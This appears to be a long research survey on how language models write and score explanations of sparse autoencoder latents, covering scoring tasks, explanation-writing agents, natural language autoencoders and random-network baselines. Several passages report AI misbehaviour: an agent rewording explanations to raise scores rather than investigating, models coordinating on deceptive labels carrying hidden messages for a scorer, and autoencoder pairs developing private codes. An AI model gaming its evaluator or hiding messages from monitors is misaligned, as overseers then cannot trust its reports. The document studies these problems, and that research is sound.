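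In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five passages, and answers 1 for each passage where it expects the latent to be active and 0 for the others. In fuzzing, each passage has markers around some of its tokens, and the scorer judges whether those tokens activate the latent. Suppose the explanation is "positions in American football" and the passage is about line coaches, but the markers are around "about" and "men". The right answer is 0, even though the passage is about football.

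Embedding scoring does not require the scorer to write an answer. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the cosine similarity between them serves as the confidence that the passage activates the latent. The score is the AUROC. Surprisal scoring also yields an AUROC, but its measure of confidence is how much the explanation helps a language model predict the passage:

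$$\log p(s \mid z) - \log p(s \mid z_0)$$

Here *s* is the passage, *z* is the explanation, and *z*<sub>0</sub> is a dummy explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference should be larger for passages that activate the latent.

The table below gives the cost of testing each explanation on 100 passages. Llama 70B is the scorer for simulation, fuzzing and detection. The last column gives the Spearman correlation with simulation scores over 800 explanations of latents from the open model Gemma 2 9B. Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of values.

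| Task | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | – |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | – |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 |
| Surprisal | – | 0.15 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, but the providers of leading commercial models do not supply them. Anyone who uses such a model as the scorer has to use the slower form, which costs about $219,000 per 100,000 latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

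Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both give high scores to explanations that identify the right tokens, while detection gives high scores to explanations that identify the right kind of passage. For example, one latent is active on words such as "is" in phrases like "This is needed because". Its explanation, which described linking verbs, often in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but the explanation did not help it pick out the right passages because nearly every passage contains a linking verb.

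Fuzzing and simulation can disagree too. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to distinguish marked addresses from other marked text, but simulation required it to predict which parts of an address the latent was active on, which the explanation did not specify. A low correlation with simulation therefore doesn't prove that a scoring task is bad, and Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one task. They also propose intervention scoring, which tests whether an explanation describes the latent's effect on the subject model's output.

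Checking an explanation costs more than writing it, even with the cheaper tasks. At the prices in the table, testing a million explanations by detection would cost about 5,900 dollars. Paulo and colleagues give 200 dollars for writing them, which looks too low. The 40 examples for each latent contain 1,280 tokens, which at the same price per token would cost about 440 dollars per million latents before counting the instructions. Even with this correction, testing the explanations would cost several times as much as writing them.

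Purity scoring, from the evaluation framework *FADE* (2025), measures how well the latent's activations pick out passages that fit the explanation. The scorer rates passages from 0 (the concept is absent) to 2 (it is clearly present), without predicting any activations. As *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes the procedure, researchers discard the passages rated 1, sort the rest by the latent's real activation from highest to lowest, and compute the average precision. Suppose the sorted ratings are 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0. The share of 2s up to and including each 2 is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average of these is 0.92. If an unrelated passage activates the latent strongly, it lands near the top and lowers the score.

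### The SAEBench protocol

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned a form of detection into a standard test for comparing SAEs. They take 1,000 latents that are not dead and record their activations on 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text, divided into 128-token windows. GPT-4o mini writes the explanations and scores them.

The explainer receives two kinds of windows, with markers around the active tokens. Some are the windows with the highest activations. The protocol samples the others in proportion to their activation, so a window with an activation of 6 is three times as likely to appear as one with an activation of 2. The paper's description of the protocol doesn't include the number of windows of either kind.

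For each latent, the scorer receives 14 windows in random order and without markers: two with the highest activations, two drawn in proportion to activation, and ten drawn at random. It predicts which windows activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. Averaging over the latents gives a score for the whole SAE. The test takes about nine minutes per SAE on a single graphics card.

Because the ten random windows rarely activate a given latent, a typical test has four active windows and ten inactive ones. A scorer that is right about three of the active windows and nine of the inactive ones has an accuracy of 12/14, or 0.857. A scorer that ignored the explanation and always answered "no" would get 10/14, or 0.714, so the first scorer is only halfway between that and a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive windows, separates the two scorers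 more clearly. The first gets (0.75 + 0.9)/2 = 0.825, and the second gets 0.5.

Plain accuracy also penalizes both kinds of error equally: missing an active window or wrongly choosing an inactive one lowers the score by 1/14, or about 0.07. Under balanced accuracy, a missed window lowers the score by 0.125 and a false alarm by 0.05, because there are fewer active windows than inactive ones. With only 14 windows, the score for a single latent is coarse, but averaging over 1,000 latents makes an SAE's score much steadier.

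Other papers use the same idea with different samples and statistics. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing explanations by testing the explanations on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent, with ten of the activating passages taken from each tenth of the activation range. They report accuracy, and always answering "no" would score 0.5 because the two groups are equal in size. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use the ten most strongly activating passages and ten random ones, and report AUROC. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 of each, plus up to 50 harder negatives, on which a latent with a similar direction is active. A Qwen model and a Mistral model write its explanations, and each tests the other's.

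A score of 0.8 therefore means different things in different papers, even when the task has the same name. The task itself can also differ. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for a single number for each text.

### Where researchers use the scores

SAEBench compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, one of which is autointerpretability. Karvonen and colleagues published the results on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up the latents of open models. Van der Ben and colleagues call autointerpretability scores the main instrument for assessing how interpretable an SAE's latents are, but the scores often fail to distinguish between designs and can miss defects that other measures detect. In SAEBench, the scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but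 feature absorption got worse, so more latents had unexpected gaps. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight measures into one number, because the right weights depend on what the SAE is for.

Other uses depend on individual latents. Researchers who trace a circuit, or steer a model by changing one latent, must choose which latents to work with, and an average over the dictionary doesn't help them choose. On Neuronpedia, each latent has a page with its activating examples and an explanation written by a language model. Paulo and colleagues contributed the explanations for several SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many people who rely on such an explanation will never have seen how it was tested.

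The labels also matter outside the study of language models. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses latents to tell AI-written text from human writing. It describes the usual label as 10 to 20 tokens long, with a simulation test to check it. It also cites earlier work in which a latent labelled "mentions issues related to food safety" predicted low restaurant ratings. If that label were wrong, the latent might still predict low ratings, but it would not show what diners dislike.

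### Agents that test an explanation before giving it

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats an explanation as a hypothesis that should distinguish the intended property from the alternatives. Activating examples are often not enough to test this, as with "walked north" and the latent for directional movement. An agent, a language model that can run experiments and act on the results, can run such a phrase through the subject model and check the latent's activation. OpenAI reported in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanation based on their activations. MAIA, an early agent for image models, extended this by generating and editing images to test its hypotheses.

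SAGE (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for SAE latents. It starts with ten strongly activating examples and four candidate explanations. For each candidate, it writes a text that should activate the latent and measures the activation. It can then accept, reject or refine the candidate, or test it again with a different text. At the end, it combines the accepted candidates, so the explanation of a latent with two meanings can include both. SAGE uses OpenAI's GPT-5 for all the roles.

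The standard procedure labeled one latent in an SAE-like dictionary for the language model Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't". For another latent, which responds to locks in computer code, SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door" and found that the ordinary sense of the word did not activate the latent.

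Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the standard procedure on ten latents from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 for both methods. New texts written from the explanations activated the latent at an average rate of 0.30 with the standard procedure and 0.59 with SAGE. Accuracy in predicting activations on held-out text rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. SAGE refines its explanations with a test that closely resembles the first measure, so that measure was likely to improve. Predictive accuracy is better evidence that the explanations became more accurate in general, and it did not improve on one layer of Qwen3-4B.

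For each hypothesis, InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and also 12 matched controls that should not. It then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises them based on the weakest results. If several distinct explanations do about equally well, it reports that the latent may have more than one meaning.

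A refined explanation ranked first for about 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four refined explanations competed with one original, and if all five were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time. Individual cases are more convincing. The original explanation of one latent mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed that the latent responds to informal French, which all four refined versions mentioned.

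The most recent of these agents is DAFI, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*. It explains both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. To test the first part, a language model writes some prompts that fit the explanation and some that fall just outside it. If *A* is the share of fitting prompts that activate the latent, and *B* the share of outside prompts that do not, the score is their harmonic mean:

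$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

If every prompt that fits the explanation activates the latent, but so do half of the prompts that don't fit, *A* is 1, *B* is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. An explanation can therefore score poorly even when all the prompts that fit it activate the latent. DAFI revises its explanation for up to ten rounds. On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, it scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Part of the gap may come from the choice of test, since DAFI uses this score to guide its revisions and SAGE does not.

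DAFI can also work without a large body of text. It inserts words from the subject model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ..." and records which ones activate the latent. Explanations that began this way reached 88.5% after revision. This is useful for someone who wants to study a few latents and has no stored activations, but a word in a short template cannot show everything a latent responds to in longer passages.

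Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per latent, roughly 45 times as many as a detection test on 100 passages, and SAGE uses slightly more. Liu and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without a usage limit on a smaller sample of 25 latents. It reached 94% but used 13.3 million tokens per latent. Even at DAFI's rate, explaining one dictionary of 16,000 latents would take about 12 billion tokens. For now, agents are practical for latents someone has already singled out, and labels for whole dictionaries still come mostly from a single reading of activating examples.

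## In what sense is scoring by language models circular?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call automated scoring "self-referential" because language models both write and grade the explanations and the grader's mistakes may go unnoticed.

The charge that scoring by language models is circular combines three claims. The first is that "interpretable" has come to describe any feature whose activations one language model can predict from a sentence written by another. The second is that the explainer and scorer have similar training and make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. The third is that researchers choose and tune explanations to get high scores, and so end up with explanations that suit the scorer.

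### The reply from the activations

The strongest reply to the charge of circularity is that the scorer predicts where the latent is active, rather than giving an opinion of the explanation, and its predictions are compared with the real activations. Those activations come from the subject model and the SAE, and neither the explainer nor the scorer can influence them. If an explainer labelled the Golden Gate Bridge latent "recipes for soup", a scorer relying on that label would predict activity in passages about soup and none in passages about San Francisco. Both predictions would be wrong, so the score would be low.

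Kim, Lee and colleagues rely on this reply. Their system uses Llama 3.1 70B to write some of the explanations and score all of them, which could lead to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. They expect the risk to be smaller because the scoring tasks are classifications rather than open-ended judgements of quality.

The reply shows only that a false explanation can fail. The test passages may not include any that the explanation gets wrong, as with "walked north" and the latent for directional movement. The score also depends on how the scorer applies the explanation. Suppose a latent is active on all formal writing, the explainer calls it "legal text", and the scorer tends to count any formal passage as legal. The two mistakes cancel, so the false explanation gets a high score. Part of a score may also not depend on the explanation at all. *Scoring Explanations Without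 Reading Them* (2026) counts a score as evidence only if the scorer beats every rule that ignores the explanation.

### Interpretable to whom?

It is fine to define a term by a test. A publisher could usefully define a readable text as one that nine out of ten schoolchildren can answer questions about, as long as everyone remembered that the readers tested were schoolchildren. Autointerpretability scores come from tests given to language models, but people tend to read them as measurements of what humans can understand.

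If interpretability is defined only as predictability by another model, a latent can become more "interpretable" when someone uses a better scorer, even though the latent has not changed. The test also doesn't require an explanation to mean the same thing to people as it does to models. Kim, Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels for features. Under this definition, a label with a hidden message for the scorer would count as a good explanation.

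The claim about definition fairly describes how people often use the word, but researchers can easily avoid the problem. They can report how accurately a named model predicted a latent's activations from a short sentence, and leave open whether people would understand the latent. The claims about shared error and selection are harder to address because they cast doubt on the evidence.

### How much is agreement worth?

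Suppose two judges answer the same yes/no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. So they agree on 68% of the questions, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If they make the same errors, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, which is no better than one judge alone.

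Most real cases lie in between. If *c* is the probability that the second judge is wrong on a question that the first gets wrong, their accuracy when they agree is

$$\frac{0.6+0.2c}{0.6+0.4c}$$

The judges are independent when *c* = 0.2. When *c* = 0.6, the accuracy is 0.72/0.84, or about 86%, so the second judge improves accuracy by less than half as much as an independent one would.

This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to a detection score, which compares the scorer's answers with activations, not with the explainer's answers. It does apply whenever someone treats agreement among models as a sign of truth, as in *DECODE*. For each of 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, *DECODE* collects explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, splits them into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and computes a consensus score. If each explainer offers a single phrase,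 the score is 1/3 when only two of the three match and 1 when all three do. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the explainers may agree because they share a bias, so they show the consensus next to three kinds of interpretability score and have people inspect a sample of latents.

There is good evidence that language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, mostly with ten options, pairs of models from a group of 349 agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors,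 even when their companies and architectures differed.

These correlations also produce a form of self-preference, even without favouritism. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that each judge they tested overrated models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company or family.

Judgements of quality show a similar pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, on 5,003 grading decisions from public benchmarks. On all seven sets of questions with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, average agreement was 0.38 among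 the judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

Human labels can also be wrong, and Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy labels or an unstated grading convention could produce part of the pattern. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models graded more harshly on average than the human raters. If the raters had been told to be lenient and the models had not, the models would agree with each other for a harmless reason.

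Some biases have been easier to separate from legitimate differences in standards. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how answers were presented but kept their content, for instance by putting "GPT-2:" in front of an answer or adding that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Such cues shifted the scores given by seven judges from several model families, and negative cues had the larger effect. Human raters confirmed that answer quality stayed the same under two kinds of change that involved rewriting the prose, added length and a more scholarly tone.

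Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a possible bias of a different kind. Models answered questions about their own behaviour, and 151 people and three language-model judges rated samples of that behaviour. On one of five traits, responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with the human ratings. No judge rated models from its own company, so ordinary self-preference can't explain the gap. But the gap appeared on only one trait, in a sample of 25 models, with a *p*-value of 0.04 and no correction for multiple tests, and Contreras calls it suggestive. There was a clearer difference in sensitivity to length, as the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count and the human ratings at 0.44.

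None of these studies measured errors in explaining or scoring latents. A detection scorer does not rate the quality of an explanation, so a flattering note placed before the explanation cannot directly affect the score. The findings apply more directly to tests in which a model decides whether a text fits a description, such as purity scoring, or writes the texts itself. If the model is wrong about what the description covers, other models may well make the same mistake.

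Weaknesses shared by the explainer and the scorer can also hide good explanations. One latent in a study described below is active on tokens that end in "u", but a language model explained it as detecting short substrings, probably because models process text as tokens rather than letters. A scorer with the same weakness could apply the correct explanation poorly, even if a person supplied it. The latent would then be scored as uninterpretable even though a person could easily describe it.

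### Exchanging models between families

The obvious remedy is to take the explainer and the scorer from different model families. Changing only one of them is not enough. Van der Ben and colleagues compared explanations by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, and used Gemini Flash to score both. Keeping the scorer fixed removed one source of variation, but it meant that Gemini Flash scored its own explanations as well as those of GPT-4o mini. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases they used to test whether wording affects scores. They warn that shared biases may have made the scores look more stable than they are, and recommend using a different model to write the paraphrases.

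A full exchange has each model score both sets of explanations. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Explainer | Scored by model A | Scored by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Model A looks like the better explainer by 6 points if we use only the first column, but model B leads by 2 if we use only the second. Averaged over both scorers, A is slightly better, at 0.82 to B's 0.80. Scores average 0.83 when a model grades its own explanations and 0.79 when it grades the other's, a difference of 4 points. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a similar design, in which Qwen and Mistral models score each other's explanations.

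The exchange can reveal a bias that belongs to one family, but not one that A and B share, because a shared bias raises or lowers all four numbers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, with other characteristics held fixed, two models from the same company agreed on more of their joint errors than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in one dataset and about 2 in the other. These differences are small next to average agreement rates of 42% and 60%. On this evidence, cross-family scoring is worth doing because it takes little effort, but most of the correlation between models would remain.

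### Selecting explanations by score

Choosing the explanation with the highest score inflates that score even if the scorer is unbiased. Suppose a researcher tests several wordings, each with a long-run accuracy of 0.8, on separate random samples of 100 passages. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 0.04. The highest score will average about 0.85 with five wordings and about 0.89 with 45.

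Testing the winning wording on new passages brings its expected score back to 0.80. But if it won because it is easy for this particular scorer to apply, it will have the same advantage on the new passages. To detect that, the researcher would need to use another scorer or human raters.

The selection can also happen during training. *SAEExplainer* (2026) fine-tunes a model on Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o mini wrote, and then applies preference optimisation guided by activations. This selection is partly useful, because explanations that predict activations better are often more accurate, and an explainer trained to produce them should improve. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) similarly has agents refine their explanations through targeted experiments, on the hypothesis that some features only seem inexplicable because earlier methods allowed a single attempt. Selection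 becomes a problem when the wording that would raise the score differs from the wording that would better explain the feature.

### The SPAR study

Parkhamchuk and Payne ran into this problem in a project for the research programme SPAR, which they described on the forum LessWrong in 2026. They began by inspecting delphi's explanations for the first 50 latents of an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent was about the next token, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the long explanations used 89 words to list days of the week and time expressions, a pattern the researchers described in 14.

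They then built an agent to fix these failures. It could look at weaker activations, write texts to test a hypothesis, amplify a latent to see how the model's output changed, and request scores for its draft explanations. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, which also wrote delphi's explanations and did the scoring.

For comparison, interpretability experts wrote explanations by hand. They used the tools on Neuronpedia, including steering and tests on new prompts, and tried to meet the same criteria the researchers used to judge delphi. The scores for the 27 latents that all three methods covered were as follows.

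| Measure | Experts | Agent | delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Latents with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The scorer may be biased against careful explanations. The experts nearly matched the other methods on embedding scores, which come from comparing vectors, but fell 20 to 27 points behind delphi on the two tasks that require Haiku to apply the explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts described weaker activations and exceptions as well as the main pattern, and that these qualifications led the scorer to make mistakes.

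One latent supports this reading especially well. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation, that the latent is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%. Applied correctly, both explanations would match every passage that contains "so far". They could differ only on passages with "thus far" or "to date", which are probably too rare to explain the 38-point gap. Most of the gap must therefore come from how Haiku applied the longer explanation.

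On the other reading, the experts' explanations were simply worse, at least for predicting activations. For one latent, they wrote that it predicts a next token related to applications. That may describe the latent well, but it does little to help a scorer recognise the passages that come before such a token. The explanation scored 55% on detection, while delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Another expert explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5%, below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. If a capable reader applies an explanation backwards, it may be badly written even if it is true. The similar embedding scores are also weak evidence of equal quality, because embeddings capture the topic of a passage better than an exact pattern of tokens.

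The researchers lean towards a third possibility, that many latents are too messy for any short explanation to do well. The best scores did fall from 91.6% for latents whose activation is concentrated on one token to 76.7% for the most diffuse ones. Messiness may explain why the agent could not beat delphi, but it can't explain the experts' results, because the experts averaged 70.0% and the agent 91.6% on the five most concentrated latents, which should be the easiest to describe.

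The experiment can't show how much of the gap is due to the scorer and how much to the experts, because no second model scored the explanations and no group of people applied both sets to the same passages. Even if the gap came from Haiku, the reason may be that a small model handles qualified sentences badly, not that it is biased toward wording from its own model family. A larger model from the same company might do better.

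The study gives clearer evidence about the effects of selecting explanations by score. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its explanations drifted towards the style of delphi's, because that style got higher scores. On one latent, the agent tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then made 45 attempts to reword its explanation to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating further. It seldom used the steering tool, because knowing a latent's effect on the output did not raise its scores. In several runs it found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. A simple script that tried different strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both delphi and the agent.

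Parkhamchuk and Payne also cite the 0.81 correlation between the agent's scores and delphi's as a sign of convergence. That correlation would arise anyway if some latents are easier to explain than others. The run logs are better evidence because they show the agent giving up on experiments to work on its wording.

### Explanations that rebuild the activation

A different design dispenses with the scorer's yes/no answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that explains a whole activation vector instead of a single latent. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both adapted from copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only this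 text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{h}-R(z)\|^2\right]$$

Here **h** is the activation, *z* is the text the verbaliser writes for it, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write texts that lead to a small reconstruction error.

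Training the two parts from unmodified copies of the model was unstable, so the team first trained them on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This first stage usually gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for moving too far from the initial style helped keep the text readable.

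The method answers part of the circularity objection. The target is the complete activation vector, so the text has to contain much more information than a scorer needs to sort passages into active and inactive. No one has to choose test passages, and a vague description that fits half of all texts will not produce a good reconstruction. Another model also did better on several tests with known answers, such as identifying properties of the original text, when given explanations from later in training.

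But the conditions behind the shared-error and selection claims are present here in an extreme form. The verbaliser and the reconstructor start as copies of one model, learn from the same summaries, and then train together. The verbaliser is rewarded for content only to the extent that the reconstructor can use its text, so the two could in principle develop a code that no one else can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, and the size of this drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or paragraph order, but it doesn't rule out false claims that survive translation, such as a wrong name that the reconstructor has learned to associate with something else.

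In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of that kind in small models trained on artificial stories, where the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, reconstruction came to depend on some false statements. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output, the share of these coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Using an independent reconstructor is analogous to cross-family scoring, and it worked well here because only the original verbaliser and reconstructor shared the code.

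Dingeto tested a released NLA for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B by changing specific claims in its explanations to false alternatives. The change noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses many claims that do matter, so the true share is higher. Still, reconstruction held up when the explanations were paraphrased and got much worse when their content words were hidden, which suggests that it depends much more on the general topic than on the details.

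The details in the explanations are often wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that says a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly states that the text reveals someone's real name, but gives the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". For four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the explanations' claims. Yet a language model given the same explanations could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

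Some of the unsupported claims may be true of the activation. If a model is planning a word it has not written yet, a correct report of that plan has no support in the text so far. The figures therefore do not measure how often NLAs are wrong about the model's internal state. They also depend on a language model as judge again, though this one could check each claim against the text.

Training does not seem to remove the false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, but so did the useful information in the explanations. Lek and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and Turner, in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but their explanations differed in plausibility.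 Evidently, explanations can say quite different things and still get similar reconstruction scores.

The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues consider an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, with length 1. If **μ** is the average of the activations that are still possible after reading the explanation, the smallest expected error for a reconstruction of length 1 is

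$$2-2\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|$$

Without an explanation, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them, but right and left still average to zero, so the error remains 2. "Right or up" also rules out two, but reduces the error to about 0.59. One proposal is to give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and ask it to remove the noise, so that ruling out directions helps with both explanations. In the three models tested, this kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

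In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise the more basic objection that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Suppose an explanation describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If the second part were replaced with a false account of the model's purpose, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

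Anthropic's own experiment partly answers this. Deleting true claims from explanations raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, so the score has some connection with truth. But the effect was noisy, and deleting false claims related to the text raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right region of activation space, and that true claims are on average the closest. The experiment tested only claims about the input text. No one has shown the same pattern for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the ones that make NLAs attractive.

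Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that such claims need other evidence, and recommend reading NLA explanations for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses. In one case, the explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The team changed the explanation to one about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half of the time. This supports the explanation because the rhyme might not have changed.

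The evidence about beliefs is less direct. NLA explanations referred to testing more often on safety evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the team made the test prompts more realistic. This is consistent with a model that suspects it is being tested, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only detects artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way.

Practical tests have given mixed results. Without access to a deliberately misaligned model's training data, agents with an NLA could discover why it behaved as it did, but agents with an SAE did not do so reliably. In CHIVE, a later Anthropic evaluation, agents predicted how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Those with tools for reading activations, including NLAs, did no better than those that had only read the transcript.

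## Do the scores tell a trained network from a random one?

Researchers can test a score without knowing the right explanation of any latent. They run the whole procedure on a null model, which lacks the property the score is meant to detect, and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, a high score on the real model is not evidence of that property.

The best-known null model is a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner in 2009. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number and some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) finds similar results in a language model with random weights, where some activations correlate with whether a film review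 is positive. A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but it would not help with results that clearly beat chance and are still no better than what a random network gives.

### Random weights, real text

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found results of this harder kind for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each trained model and four altered versions of it, they trained SAEs on the residual stream, the activations that every layer reads and adds to. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

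| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Step 0 | random, as before training | random, as before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random, at the trained scale | random, at the trained scale |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | learned | random, at the trained scale |
| Control | new noise each time a token occurs | learned |

"At the trained scale" means the random numbers have the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix they replace. The scale matters because training changes the size of the weights, and on several measures the re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did.

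For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen latents and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROCs of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. The gap did not widen when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, or varied the dictionary size on a 160-million-parameter model.

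The control keeps all the learned weights after the embeddings, but "record" enters as a different random vector each time, so the network can't recognise its input. The random versions lose the learned weights but keep the input recognisable. Scores fell sharply in the control and stayed high in the random versions, so in these tests they depended mainly on whether each token had a consistent vector.

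The scores were somewhat sensitive to the SAE's training. An SAE trained on only a million tokens of Pythia 1B's activations scored much worse in later layers. But another SAE for the same model, with a very small dictionary and only four latents active per token, scored about the same as the standard one, though it reconstructed the activations far less well.

### Single tokens and abstract features

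Heap and colleagues had expected the latents of random networks to be simpler, and they looked for a number that would show it. They took the activating examples of each latent and measured how its activation was distributed over different tokens. If *q<sub>v</sub>* is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *v*, the entropy of this distribution is

$$H=-\sum_v q_v\log q_v$$

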